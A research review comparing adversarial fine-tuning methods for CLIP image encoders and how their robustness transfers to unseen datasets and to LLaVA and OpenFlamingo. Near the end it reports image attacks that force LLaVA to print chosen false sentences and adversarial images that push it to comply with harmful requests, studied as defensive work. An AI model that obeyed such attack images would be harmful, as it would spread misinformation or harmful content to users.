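*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) offers some evidence that model size may also matter. Across 36 image models, ten times as much training data was associated with a 3.2% fall in attack success rate, and ten times as many weights with a 13.4% fall. But most of these models had only ordinary training, and the attackers could not see their weights, so the figures may not carry over to adversarial training.

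More recent work has extended the large-scale approach without testing its components separately. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) finds that image encoders with large-scale adversarial training on images and text consistently make multimodal models more robust than lightly fine-tuned encoders do, and that adversarial training of the whole multimodal model helps further. In the earlier LLaVA experiments of Malik and colleagues, captions of COCO photographs attacked at 4/255 scored 76.6 with AdvXL's largest encoder and 35.1 with FARE's. Another difference between the two setups is that they had trained LLaVA's language model to work with the AdvXL encoder but not with FARE's.

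## Does the text do the work?

CLIP learns from captions in pretraining, some fine-tuning losses use class names or captions, and the finished model classifies each image by comparing it with class names. A zero-shot classifier needs those class names to define its classes, but researchers disagree about whether text matters in fine-tuning. If the structure of language makes robustness transfer to new tasks, a loss with meaningful text should do better than the same loss with no text or the wrong text. Text in the loss should make little difference if preserving the pretrained model is enough for robustness to transfer.

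### Fine-tuning without text

FARE is the strongest evidence that fine-tuning can work without text, because its loss contains only image embeddings. In the main comparison by Cui and colleagues, which used CLIP ViT-B/32 and a perturbation budget of 2/255, FARE averaged 57.1% clean and 29.3% robust accuracy over 16 datasets. TeCoA, which trains on class names, averaged 49.2% and 26.3%. FARE's lead in robust accuracy was about four points at budgets of 3/255 and 4/255, and between 2.5 and 5 points with three other image encoders. At 1/255 the two methods were nearly equal.

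However, each method kept its own training settings, and TeCoA's probably lowered its scores. Under attack on ImageNet, TeCoA scored 23.3% and FARE 23.8%, although TeCoA should be ahead there because it learns from ImageNet's labels and FARE does not. When Schlarmann and colleagues trained both methods with the same recipe, TeCoA led on ImageNet by 53.2% to 32.9% with ViT-B/32 at 1/255. The table gives their averages over 13 unseen datasets, with the same budget in training and testing.

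| Model and budget | TeCoA, clean | FARE, clean | TeCoA, robust | FARE, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, 1/255 | 53.1% | 60.5% | 38.2% | 38.0% |
| ViT-L/14, 2/255 | 60.0% | 67.0% | 43.6% | 43.1% |
| ViT-L/14, 4/255 | 54.2% | 61.1% | 31.9% | 32.4% |

With equal training, FARE keeps its lead of about seven points in clean accuracy, but the difference in robust accuracy disappears. TeCoA holds up better against attacks larger than those used in training. When the ViT-B/32 models trained at 1/255 were attacked at 2/255, TeCoA scored 26.6% and FARE 20.1%. But at the attack size used in training, FARE's loss, which uses no class names, made CLIP about as robust on unseen classes as TeCoA's loss, which is built on them. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that fine-tuning needs text for robustness to transfer.

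### Text in the pretrained target

Supporters of the language view can reply that FARE uses text indirectly. It trains the new encoder to reproduce the original CLIP's embeddings, which CLIP learned from 400 million image–text pairs. An image's original embedding determines its similarity to "cat", "dog" and every other phrase, so staying close to that embedding limits how far any of these similarities can change.

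The reply is sound, but it implies that most of the preservation view is right. If CLIP's pretraining has already put the necessary information from text into the image embeddings, fine-tuning only has to preserve them. FARE can't show whether robustness would transfer equally well from a target that text had not influenced, because any target from CLIP's image encoder reflects its training on captions. Shafahi and colleagues and Nern and colleagues provide some evidence from image classifiers trained without captions. These classifiers kept part of their robustness on new tasks, but only after a new last layer was trained on labelled images of the new classes.

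### Captions added to a text-free loss

QT-AFT adds a caption loss to FARE's loss, so FARE is QT-AFT with a caption weight of zero. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* used both methods to train CLIP ViT-B/16 on ImageNet, with ten PGD steps and two passes over the data. Under attack at 4/255, FARE averaged 22.4% accuracy on 16 unseen datasets. Caption weights of 1, 5, 10 and 15 raised this to 24.7%, 24.9%, 25.8% and 24.4%, so most of the gain came with the smallest weight. No accuracy result has been published for the caption loss without FARE's loss, so it is unclear how well captions would work alone.

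The next table compares different texts in the same loss. It also gives averages without PCAM, where FARE again seems to have assigned nearly every image the same label.

| Text in the loss | Robust, 16 datasets | Robust, without PCAM |
|---|---|---|
| None (FARE) | 22.4% | 20.7% |
| Class names | 23.3% | 22.2% |
| Captions without nouns | 23.2% | 22.8% |
| Captions with the words shuffled | 24.0% | 23.0% |
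| Captions without function words | 24.9% | 24.0% |
| Nouns only | 25.6% | 24.1% |
| Full captions | 25.8% | 24.6% |

Full captions did best, as the language view predicts, but badly damaged captions also helped. A caption without its nouns gives little information about what is in the picture, but training on such captions still beat FARE by about two points outside PCAM. This may be because the loss trains the model to pick each image's caption from the 128 in its batch, and even a damaged caption can distinguish its image from the other 127. The encoder may then learn to keep images distinct under attack, which would require the captions to differ from one another but not to be especially meaningful. Pairing each image with another image's caption throughout training would test this explanation.

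*Quality Text, Robust Vision* concludes from the shuffled captions that word order matters. But the list of nouns, which has no grammar, scored almost as well as the full captions, so this conclusion is doubtful. Small differences in the table could also be noise from single training runs.

The comparisons by Cui and colleagues confirm that captions help but suggest a smaller effect. With ImageNet as the source dataset, QT-AFT's robust accuracy was 29.9% and FARE's 29.3% for ViT-B/32. For three other encoders the gain was 0.3 to 1.4 points, and the largest gain came with a loss of more than six points in clean accuracy. With CC3M, a dataset of web images and captions, as the source, QT-AFT led FARE by 1.5 to 2.5 points on three different image–text models. Web captions describe a wider range of things than ImageNet's images contain, which may be why they helped more.

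If training with captions helped the encoder recognise more in attacked images generally, it should also help language models that use the encoder to process images. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* put the FARE and QT-AFT encoders into LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, another large vision-language model, and attacked both models on two captioning and two question-answering datasets. FARE did better than QT-AFT in six of the eight tests, so the captions may help only in tasks where CLIP's own text encoder supplies the classes.

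Changing the text has also improved robustness less than some changes to the training target. SAFT's descriptions added about one point to robust accuracy under AutoAttack, while the soft targets in *AGFT* added more than six points under PGD with the same class names as TeCoA. CLIP computes soft targets by comparing images with class names, so they still depend on text, and the result shows only that fine-tuning can improve greatly without better text.

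### How far attacks move images from their texts

*Quality Text, Robust Vision* attributes the advantage of captions to the attacks they produce in training. To support this, it repeatedly attacked 10,000 ImageNet images with PGD, using a different loss each time, and measured the cosine similarity of each attacked image to the original image, to the phrase with its class name, and to its caption.

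| Loss that the attack raises | Original image | Class name | Caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1.000 | 0.285 | 0.313 |
| Class names (TeCoA) | 0.597 | 0.120 | 0.203 |
| Distance from the original (FARE) | 0.271 | 0.170 | 0.157 |
| Captions | 0.576 | 0.199 | 0.100 |
| FARE's distance and class names | 0.404 | 0.099 | 0.155 |
| FARE's distance and captions (QT-AFT) | 0.370 | 0.171 | 0.091 |

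The paper concludes that TeCoA's attacks mainly reduce similarity to the class name and barely affect the rest of the image's meaning. The figures show a smaller difference between these two effects. TeCoA's attack lowered similarity to the caption by about a third and rotated the image embedding by about 53 degrees. FARE's attack, which used no text, lowered similarity to the caption even more. An attack that moves an image embedding far from its original position tends to move it away from all the texts that describe the image. Adding captions makes the attack more selective, moving the embedding further from the caption but less overall.

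How selective an attack appears also depends on the measure. Zhang and colleagues scored their attacked animal images by comparing parts of each image with written descriptions of its class, and only 28.6% scored lower than their originals.

These similarities can't show which attacks are best for training. Classification depends on the differences in similarity between classes, so an attack that lowers similarity to every class by the same amount doesn't change any predictions. The accuracy results are better evidence for using captions, and the similarity analysis offers only a possible explanation for those results.

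### TRAG with shuffled texts

Cui and colleagues came closest to changing only the meaning of the text. They fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/32 several times with TeCoA's class-name loss and the same training settings, varying only the penalty on drift. They tried plain feature matching, the full TRAG penalty, and two simplified versions of TRAG. The uniform version gives the matrices of all the class names (anchors) equal weight for every image. The shuffled version keeps each image's weights but assigns the matrices to the wrong names.

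| Penalty on drift | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Feature matching | 58.7% | 34.4% |
| Uniform anchors | 58.9% | 34.7% |
| Shuffled anchors | 58.8% | 34.8% |
| TRAG | 59.6% | 35.1% |

Matching the matrices to the right texts added 0.8 points of clean accuracy and 0.3 points of robust accuracy. Even compared with a penalty that uses no text, TRAG gained less than one point on either measure. Cui and colleagues take the lower scores of the other versions as support for their design. The differences are in the expected direction, but without repeated runs, the 0.3-point gain could easily be due to chance.

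The shuffled version is also a limited test of whether the words' meaning matters. Its matrices still come from CLIP's text encoder, and those for different words may favour many of the same directions, so assigning them to the wrong names could change little. Cui and colleagues also found that changing the list of anchors had little effect. With only the ten CIFAR-10 class names, TRAG still beat every earlier method in their main comparison on both clean and robust accuracy. Longer lists improved clean accuracy, while robust accuracy was highest with the 1,000 ImageNet names and slightly lower with the much longer ImageNet-21K list. Ten names of animals and vehicles are unlikely to capture how types of flowers or textures differ, so most of TRAG's advantage must come from other parts of the method or its training.

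The class-name loss is one possible explanation. FARE, which matches features without that loss, has 29.3% robust accuracy, compared with 34.4% for feature matching with it. But the two models were also trained differently. The model with the loss was trained for five passes over ImageNet with five PGD steps, while FARE was trained for two passes, and its own recipe has ten PGD steps and half the learning rate. Such settings can affect robustness. When Schlarmann and colleagues trained FARE at 4/255 with ten times their usual learning rate, robust accuracy at that budget rose from 21.9% to 23.8% on unseen datasets and from 14.8% to 20.2% on ImageNet.

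The average of 16 datasets also includes ImageNet, where the class-name loss has the advantage of labels. TRAG's robust accuracy there was almost 18 points higher than FARE's, enough to add 1.1 points to the average. Feature matching with class names probably benefits similarly. QT-AFT's experiment with class names is a better-controlled comparison. Adding them to FARE's loss improved robust accuracy on unseen datasets by only 0.9 points, or 1.5 without PCAM.

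Increasing the weight on TRAG's penalty, which reduces the relative influence of the class-name loss, raised clean accuracy and lowered robust accuracy, so the class-name loss seems to supply some of the robustness. But that loss uses both the text embeddings and the correct label for every image, and the labels could help the encoder resist attacks even if the class vectors had no meaning.

### Distance from the original embedding

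The drift measurements by Cui and colleagues on unseen datasets test whether preserving the pretrained model only means keeping embeddings close to where they started. If so, FARE should be the most robust method. The measurements include the squared distance under attack and relation error, which is the divergence between the original model's class probabilities for the clean image and the new model's for the attacked one.

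| Method | Squared distance | Relation error | Correct answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| FARE | 0.194 | 1.187 | 39.7% |
| QT-AFT | 0.202 | 1.119 | 40.5% |
| TRAG | 0.271 | 0.995 | 46.3% |
| PMG-AFT | 0.381 | 1.183 | 42.6% |
| TeCoA | 0.476 | 1.503 | 34.5% |
| AGFT | 0.613 | 1.500 | 45.0% |

Cui and colleagues measured ten models. FARE's embeddings were the closest to the original model's, but seven of the other nine models kept more of the original's correct answers under attack. Across the ten models, the rank correlation between smaller distance and more answers kept is only 0.16, where 1 means the two orderings are identical and 0 means they have no overall agreement. The rank correlation between lower relation error and more answers kept is 0.83, so preserving an image's relations to the class texts seems to matter much more than preserving its exact position.

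AGFT is the main exception, because its softened targets raise the relation error without necessarily changing which class comes first.

These results support part of the language view, because text shows which changes to an embedding can do harm. However, relation error uses the new tasks' class names, which the defender doesn't have during training. TRAG's small gain over shuffled anchors suggests that the ImageNet names are at best a weak substitute.

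### The missing experiment

A direct test would train the same model with class vectors that differ only in meaning, then attack it on unseen tasks. No published study appears to have done this. Li and colleagues came closest, using a small network trained on CIFAR-100. After they spread out CLIP's text embeddings, the network's final robust accuracy was close to what it reached with evenly spaced vectors that had no meaning. The meaning of the class vectors therefore seems to make little difference on the source task, but this result doesn't test the language view, which is about new tasks.

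Vectors without meaning can't be extended to new class names, but the linear map that Malik and colleagues used for AdvXL's encoders offers a way around this, because it translates a model's image features back into CLIP's original embeddings. The experiment could proceed as follows:

1. Fine-tune copies of CLIP's image encoder on ImageNet with TeCoA's loss, using a different set of class vectors for each copy.
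2. Give one copy the correct text embeddings, another the same embeddings shuffled among the classes, and another random vectors with the same average similarity.
3. Give a further copy the correct embeddings after rotating them all together, which keeps every relation between classes but breaks their match with CLIP's images.
4. Keep the labels, attack, optimiser and amount of training the same, and repeat each run several times.
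5. Fit a linear map for each copy on clean ImageNet images, then measure clean and robust accuracy on tasks unlike ImageNet, such as textures, aircraft models and satellite photographs.

Shuffling keeps the spacing between the vectors the same, so spacing could not explain any change in the results. But it would also pull photographs of cats towards a text such as "fire engine", which could damage what CLIP learned in pretraining. The rotated vectors help separate that damage from the loss of meaning, because they also force the image embeddings to move but preserve the relations between classes. If they did nearly as well as the correct vectors and much better than the shuffled ones, the robustness would come from the structure of language. If they did as badly as the shuffled ones, the match with the pretrained model would matter more. Similar results from all four sets would favour the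 view that robust features are general and do not depend on the class vectors used in training.

The experiment would need fairly little compute. Fine-tuning with TeCoA took Cui and colleagues just over four hours on two consumer graphics cards, so five runs with each of the four sets of vectors would take about three and a half days.

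## How far the robustness reaches and what it costs in ordinary accuracy

Adversarial fine-tuning on ImageNet makes CLIP more robust on many other datasets, but the gains vary widely. Under attack, fine-tuned models classify most photographs of everyday objects correctly but do little better than guessing when they classify satellite photographs or identify models of aircraft. They are also less accurate than the original CLIP on unaltered images. No method is best at everything, because some that protect classification well do poorly when a language model uses the same encoder to process images.

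### Average accuracy on 16 datasets

Cui and colleagues compared seven methods on CLIP ViT-B/32 with their usual datasets and attacks, at a budget of 2/255 in both training and testing. The last two columns of the table leave out ImageNet, the source dataset.

| Method | Clean, all 16 | Robust, all 16 | Clean, without ImageNet | Robust, without ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified CLIP | 65.6% | 0.4% | 65.8% | 0.4% |
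| TeCoA | 49.2% | 26.3% | 48.8% | 26.5% |
| PMG-AFT | 54.1% | 32.0% | 53.6% | 32.0% |
| FARE | 57.1% | 29.3% | 57.1% | 29.7% |
| TGA-ZSR | 52.6% | 29.3% | 51.4% | 28.7% |
| QT-AFT | 56.1% | 29.9% | 56.1% | 30.2% |
| AGFT | 56.4% | 33.6% | 56.1% | 33.7% |
| TRAG | 59.6% | 35.1% | 58.8% | 34.7% |

Leaving out ImageNet cuts TRAG's lead over AGFT in robust accuracy from 1.5 points to 1.0. Cui and colleagues developed both methods, so a comparison by another group would be more convincing.

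On the 15 unseen datasets, each fine-tuned model keeps between 52% and 60% of its clean accuracy under attack. Much of the difference between methods therefore comes from how well they classify unaltered images. TRAG's robust accuracy is 8.1 points higher than TeCoA's, and it would still be about 5.5 points higher if TRAG kept only the same share of its clean accuracy as TeCoA.

### Individual datasets compared with guessing

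The averages combine very different results. The next table covers 12 of the unseen datasets. The guessing column gives the accuracy expected from random guessing if all classes are equally common, and the last column gives the highest robust accuracy among the seven methods.

| Dataset | Classes | Guessing | CLIP, clean | TeCoA, clean | TeCoA, robust | Best robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
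| STL-10, everyday objects | 10 | 10% | 97.3% | 90.2% | 69.2% | 81.0% |
| Caltech-101, everyday objects | 101 | 1% | 88.7% | 82.9% | 60.2% | 67.1% |
| CIFAR-10, small photographs | 10 | 10% | 87.6% | 73.5% | 42.3% | 56.8% |
| Pet breeds | 37 | 2.7% | 87.3% | 75.2% | 38.2% | 58.9% |
| CIFAR-100, small photographs | 100 | 1% | 62.6% | 40.8% | 20.9% | 33.7% |
| SUN397, scenes | 397 | 0.3% | 60.1% | 47.7% | 17.7% | 22.4% |
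| Textures | 47 | 2.1% | 41.4% | 30.7% | 17.2% | 21.4% |
| Flowers | 102 | 1% | 66.2% | 42.9% | 16.8% | 19.0% |
| Food-101, dishes | 101 | 1% | 83.5% | 41.8% | 11.4% | 19.9% |
| EuroSAT, satellite photographs | 10 | 10% | 43.7% | 19.6% | 10.9% | 11.9% |
| Car models | 196 | 0.5% | 58.6% | 25.3% | 6.1% | 12.2% |
| FGVC Aircraft, aircraft models | 100 | 1% | 19.2% | 11.3% | 2.1% | 4.8% |

TeCoA's robust accuracy looks five times higher on EuroSAT than on Aircraft, but guessing accounts for the difference. With *a* for the accuracy and *K* for the number of classes, a simple correction is

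$$\frac{a-1/K}{1-1/K}$$

It equals 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect score. TeCoA scores 0.66 on STL-10 and about 0.01 on both EuroSAT and Aircraft.

Under attack, however, accuracy can fall well below the level of guessing, as it does on EuroSAT for QT-AFT (1.6%) and TGA-ZSR (0.8%). An attacker who can change every answer reduces accuracy to zero, and the attacks on unmodified CLIP nearly do so. A robust accuracy of about 10% on EuroSAT can mean that some correct answers withstand the attack, or that the model gives most images the same answer whatever the attacker does.

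On EuroSAT, most of the accuracy is lost through fine-tuning, before any attack. CLIP classifies 43.7% of the unaltered satellite photographs correctly, and none of the fine-tuned models exceeds 22.9%. On Aircraft, CLIP had little accuracy to lose, at 19.2%, but TeCoA also retains a small share of it under attack. Its robust accuracy is only 11% of CLIP's clean accuracy, compared with 71% on STL-10.

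### Number of classes, fine detail and distance from ImageNet

Three properties of a dataset could explain these differences, and they tend to occur together. Aircraft, for example, has many classes, the classes differ in small details, and ImageNet contains few kinds of aircraft. Comparing some pairs of datasets helps to separate their effects.

With more classes, an attacker has more wrong answers to aim for and needs only one of them to score higher than the correct class. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain the same kind of small photograph, but TeCoA's robust accuracy is 42% with ten classes and 21% with a hundred. Caltech-101 and Food-101 both have 101 classes, and CLIP is almost equally accurate on them before fine-tuning, yet TeCoA's robust accuracy is 60% on Caltech-101 and 11% on Food-101. Neither the number of classes nor CLIP's original accuracy can explain that gap.

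The obvious difference between those two datasets is fine detail, since many dishes look alike while objects such as pianos and elephants are easy to tell apart. Wang and colleagues sort their test datasets into general objects, fine-grained classes, scenes, domain-specific images and medical images. When Cui and colleagues' results are grouped this way, TeCoA averages 48% robust accuracy on the five unseen general datasets and 16% on the four fine-grained ones. Robust accuracy on the fine-grained datasets ranges from 38% on pet breeds to 2% on aircraft. Pet breeds are also hard to tell apart, but ImageNet includes more than a hundred breeds of dog. Fine detail seems to reduce robustness less when the source dataset contains similar distinctions.

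A dataset can differ from ImageNet in its classes or in how its images look. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* partly separates the two by attacking a PMG-AFT model with ten-step PGD at 1/255 on datasets that share some or all of ImageNet's classes but contain different images.

| Dataset | Images | Clean | Robust | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Ordinary photographs | 61.7% | 39.4% | 64% |
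| ImageNet-R | Paintings, toys and other renditions | 59.9% | 41.0% | 68% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Black-and-white drawings | 36.9% | 25.1% | 68% |
| ObjectNet | Objects in unusual positions and settings | 21.5% | 9.6% | 45% |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs that standard models misclassify | 12.3% | 3.0% | 24% |

*Finetune Like You Pretrain* takes the smaller gains on these variants as a sign that robustness transfers poorly to other kinds of image. The last column suggests otherwise for drawings and renditions. The model recognises fewer sketches than photographs, but attacks overturn no larger a share of its correct answers on sketches. They overturn a larger share only on ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, where the model is often wrong even without an attack and probably has small margins when it is right.

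Training on the new task itself also helps separate the causes. Yang and colleagues froze a ViT-B/32 encoder already fine-tuned with TeCoA and tested several ways of adapting it to a dataset's own training images. One method trains only a new linear layer, on adversarial examples. The table compares this method with zero-shot classification by the same encoder. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under 100-step PGD at 1/255.

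| Dataset | Zero-shot | New layer trained on the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Caltech-101 | 83.9% / 74.0% | 93.9% / 88.2% |
| Pet breeds | 74.9% / 58.6% | 86.1% / 69.7% |
| Food-101 | 45.0% / 26.3% | 64.3% / 45.7% |
| Car models | 25.3% / 12.3% | 69.1% / 50.7% |
| Aircraft models | 12.5% / 5.9% | 39.5% / 25.9% |

Robust accuracy on cars and aircraft more than quadruples although the encoder stays the same. The encoder must therefore still robustly pick up much of the detail that distinguishes one car or aircraft model from another. Much of the zero-shot failure comes from class texts that no longer fit the image embeddings, or never fitted them well. Fine detail is still difficult, however. Aircraft and Caltech-101 have almost the same number of classes, but after training on each dataset's own data, robust accuracy is 26% on Aircraft and 88% on Caltech-101.

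Broader classes don't necessarily make the task easier. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaced ImageNet's class names with the names of their parent classes, such as "equine" for horses and zebras. TeCoA, PMG-AFT and FARE all had poor robust accuracy on the parent classes. Adversarial images made against the parent classes also fooled these models on the original classes, and did so more often at larger perturbation budgets.

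Dong and colleagues conclude that training on the original classes does not protect the broader parent classes. The problem is probably in the embeddings of the parent names, not in what the encoder recognises. If a model answers "horse" under every attack, a user can look up the parent class and get "equine" every time. A classifier that uses this lookup is always at least as robust on the parent classes as on the original ones. Dong and colleagues instead train against attacks at several levels of the class hierarchy at once, and report better results than earlier methods on 15 datasets.

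### Satellite, crop and medical images

Robustness on satellite photographs remains low even with a larger model. When Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP ViT-L/14 at 2/255, its robust accuracy on EuroSAT at that budget was only 12.8% with TeCoA and 6.2% with FARE. On PCAM, the tissue images with two possible answers, the original model scored only 52.0% on clean images. CLIP had almost no ability to recognise tumours before fine-tuning, so PCAM is a poor test of whether fine-tuning preserves that ability or protects it from attack.

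This weakens a claim in *Sim-CLIP* (2024), which presents another way of fine-tuning CLIP without labels. Its model trained at 4/255 beat the corresponding TeCoA and FARE models by an average of 3.4 points on six datasets under attack at 2/255. *Sim-CLIP* cites its large gains on CIFAR-100, EuroSAT and PCAM as a sign of strong generalisation across kinds of image, but the gain on PCAM is poor evidence of that.

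Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustification via Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, tested specialised images more directly. They chose EuroSAT and photographs of diseased crops and skin lesions because these differ greatly from ImageNet. They limited the total length of the attack's change to an image (the square root of the sum of the squared changes to individual values) rather than the change to each value. A length of 0.5, spread evenly over a 224 by 224 pixel image, would move each value by about a third of a level, though an attacker can concentrate it on fewer values.

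| Dataset | CLIP, clean | TeCoA, clean | TeCoA, robust | Choi and colleagues' method, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crop diseases | 20.9% | 16.0% | 2.2% | 11.5% |
| Satellite photographs | 42.6% | 25.0% | 0.6% | 29.0% |
| Skin lesions | 27.3% | 26.9% | 4.2% | 17.6% |

The three datasets have 38, ten and seven classes, so random guessing would be more accurate than TeCoA on each of them under attack. On eight more familiar datasets, including pets, food and scenes, TeCoA averaged 36.8% accuracy at the same attack budget. The skin-lesion result is the most informative because TeCoA lost almost no clean accuracy on that dataset but gained hardly any robustness.

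Choi and colleagues' method protects such images to some degree. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, removes the noise with a text-to-image diffusion model, classifies each copy with CLIP, and takes the majority vote. It also generates a few pictures from the class names and uses them to adapt both models. Its clean accuracy on EuroSAT was 45.2%, slightly above CLIP's. But the method adapts to each task in advance and needs many passes for every image, so it solves an easier problem than making one encoder robust for all tasks.

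Fine-tuning on a dataset from the same field as the new task may also help. *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* (2023) includes an experiment that adversarially fine-tuned CLIP on MIMIC, a collection of chest X-rays with radiologists' reports, and tested it zero-shot on three other X-ray collections. The survey concludes that the robustness generalises effectively to them. Because all four collections contain chest X-rays, the experiment supports transfer between hospitals and patients more than transfer between kinds of medical image.

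### The loss of clean accuracy

All seven methods in Cui and colleagues' comparison reduce CLIP's average clean accuracy, by between 6.0 points for TRAG and 16.4 for TeCoA. TeCoA loses only seven points on STL-10, but 33 on car models and 42 on Food-101. On ImageNet, the source dataset, some methods improve on the original model because they learn from ImageNet's labels. TRAG raises clean accuracy there from 61.9% to 71.2%, and TGA-ZSR raises it to 70.5%. For these two methods, ImageNet results alone would not reveal the drop in average accuracy.

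The loss of clean accuracy grows with the training budget. The next table shows results from Cui and colleagues, who attacked each model at the same budget they used to train it. The figures are averages over all 16 datasets, with clean accuracy first. Unmodified CLIP has 65.6% clean accuracy.

| Budget | TeCoA | FARE | AGFT | TRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 56.3% / 38.4% | 61.9% / 38.7% | 60.9% / 43.2% | 63.7% / 44.4% |
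| 2/255 | 49.2% / 26.3% | 57.1% / 29.3% | 56.4% / 33.6% | 59.6% / 35.1% |
| 3/255 | 42.9% / 18.9% | 52.5% / 22.8% | 52.5% / 26.6% | 56.4% / 28.1% |
| 4/255 | 37.5% / 14.0% | 47.7% / 17.9% | 49.0% / 21.4% | 54.6% / 22.2% |

Raising the perturbation budget from 1/255 to 4/255 increases TeCoA's loss of clean accuracy from 9 to 28 points and TRAG's from 2 to 11. The choice of method matters more for clean accuracy as the budget grows, while TRAG's lead over AGFT in robust accuracy stays between 0.8 and 1.6 points. Robust accuracy decreases down each column partly because the test attack also gets stronger.

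Schlarmann and colleagues compared training budgets under the same attacks, using ViT-L/14 on 13 unseen datasets. Against attacks at 2/255, training FARE at 4/255 instead of 2/255 raised robust accuracy from 43.1% to 45.9% and lowered clean accuracy from 67.0% to 61.1%. For TeCoA, the larger budget lowered clean accuracy by about six points and also slightly reduced robust accuracy, from 43.6% to 42.3%. The larger budget clearly improved robust accuracy for both methods only against attacks at 4/255, by 12 points for FARE and five for TeCoA.

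Larger models have higher robust and clean accuracy. In Cui and colleagues' tests, with training and attacks at 2/255, FARE's robust accuracy was 29.3% for ViT-B/32, 32.7% for ViT-B/16 and 45.0% for ViT-L/14, and its clean accuracy rose from 57.1% to 69.1% across these models. ViT-B/16 has about as many weights as ViT-B/32 but divides the image into four times as many patches, so the gain between those two reflects finer input more than size. The largest gain comes with ViT-L/14, which has several times as many weights.

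Part of this improvement was there before fine-tuning, since the original ViT-L/14 is also the better classifier. Schlarmann and colleagues and Cui and colleagues both used 12 of the same unseen datasets, which allows a rough comparison of the clean accuracy lost. At 2/255, TeCoA lost an average of 15.9 points with ViT-B/32 and 13.9 with ViT-L/14, while FARE lost 8.3 and 6.2. The larger model seems to lose slightly less, but the two groups used different training recipes, which could account for a gap of two points.

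Architecture can matter as much as size. Cui and colleagues also fine-tuned a version of CLIP whose image encoder is a ResNet-101, a convolutional network. With this encoder, TeCoA averaged only 31.7% clean and 16.5% robust accuracy, FARE averaged 51.9% and 20.3%, and PMG-AFT averaged 47.0% and 27.7%. FARE was ahead of PMG-AFT on both measures with ViT-L/14, but only on clean accuracy with the ResNet-101.

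### Captioning and question answering without retraining

Schlarmann and colleagues replaced the CLIP ViT-L/14 encoder in LLaVA and OpenFlamingo with a TeCoA or FARE version and left everything else unchanged. They trained neither system on captions or questions with the new encoder, so any robustness had to come from the encoder's fine-tuning on ImageNet.

The attacker knows the whole system and changes the image to make the correct captions or answers less likely:

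1. Run 100 iterations of a self-adjusting PGD attack in fast, low-precision arithmetic, and repeat it with several of the correct captions or answers as the text to suppress.
2. After each run, set aside the images whose score has already fallen below a threshold.
3. Attack the remaining images again in slower, more precise arithmetic.
4. For questions, add attacks that aim at particular wrong answers.

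Schlarmann and colleagues attacked 500 images from each dataset. The table shows the results for encoders trained at 2/255, with the clean score followed by the score under attack at 2/255. The COCO and Flickr30k scores are for captioning and use CIDEr, which measures agreement with human captions and can exceed 100. The VQAv2 and TextVQA scores are the percentage accuracy of answers to questions, which in TextVQA are about writing in the image.

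| System and task | Original CLIP | TeCoA | FARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, COCO | 115.5 / 4.0 | 98.4 / 44.2 | 109.9 / 53.6 |
| LLaVA, Flickr30k | 77.5 / 1.6 | 57.1 / 23.2 | 71.1 / 29.5 |
| LLaVA, VQAv2 | 74.5 / 2.9 | 66.9 / 33.8 | 71.7 / 34.9 |
| LLaVA, TextVQA | 37.1 / 0.5 | 24.1 / 12.1 | 31.9 / 14.7 |
| OpenFlamingo, COCO | 79.7 / 1.5 | 73.5 / 31.6 | 79.1 / 34.2 |
| OpenFlamingo, Flickr30k | 60.1 / 0.7 | 49.5 / 14.1 | 57.7 / 16.4 |
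| OpenFlamingo, VQAv2 | 48.5 / 1.8 | 46.2 / 23.5 | 47.0 / 24.0 |
| OpenFlamingo, TextVQA | 23.8 / 0.0 | 16.6 / 3.5 | 21.6 / 4.1 |

With both encoders, a good deal of robustness transfers to tasks very unlike classification. FARE leads TeCoA in every row, although the two were almost equal in robust zero-shot classification at this budget. Under attack, they keep nearly the same share of their clean scores, differing by at most about four percentage points in any row, so FARE's lead under attack comes mostly from its better performance on unaltered images. When the attack budget was twice the training budget, TeCoA overtook FARE on all four OpenFlamingo tasks.

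Some attacks try to force a specific output. Schlarmann and colleagues tried to make LLaVA print one of six chosen sentences, such as a false claim about vaccines, using 25 images for each sentence. With the original encoder, the attack succeeded every time at both 2/255 and 4/255. With the fine-tuned encoders, it never succeeded at 2/255. At 4/255, it succeeded in 3.3% of attempts against TeCoA and 2.0% against FARE when they were trained at 2/255, and never when they were trained at 4/255. Forcing an exact sentence is much harder than degrading a caption, so these encoders can block targeted attacks and still lose about half of their caption score to untargeted ones.

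The fine-tuned encoders also reduced the effect of images designed to make LLaVA comply with harmful requests. With the original encoder, such images at 16/255 raised the number of harmful responses to 40 prompts from 12 to 24. With FARE trained at 4/255, the number rose from 13 to 15, and with TeCoA it stayed at 14. Schlarmann and colleagues call this test preliminary and warn that it may overestimate robustness.

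Robust encoders make LLaVA somewhat less reliable on ordinary images. POPE tests whether a model can tell if an object is present in a picture, and its F1 score reflects both missed and invented objects. LLaVA's score fell from 84.5 to 80.8 with FARE and 75.9 with TeCoA, both trained at 2/255. Training at 4/255 lowered the scores further, to 76.3 with FARE and 72.2 with TeCoA. Accuracy on science questions with pictures fell less, from 64.5% to 63.4% with FARE and 61.1% with TeCoA at 2/255.

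### Different rankings for different tasks

Cui and colleagues repeated the LLaVA experiment with all seven methods, using the ViT-L/14 encoders from their classification tests. They tested LLaVA at 2/255 against an adaptive PGD attack and an ensemble attack. The table shows the lower of the two average results for each task, which came from the ensemble attack for COCO captions and from PGD for VQAv2.

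| Method | Robust classification, 16 datasets | COCO captions under attack | VQAv2 under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 40.0% | 40.4 | 39.8% |
| PMG-AFT | 43.4% | 35.8 | 36.1% |
| FARE | 45.0% | 70.1 | 48.1% |
| TGA-ZSR | 40.3% | 42.1 | 38.9% |
| QT-AFT | 45.4% | 71.3 | 48.0% |
| AGFT | 46.8% | 38.4 | 36.6% |
| TRAG | 49.5% | 73.5 | 48.7% |

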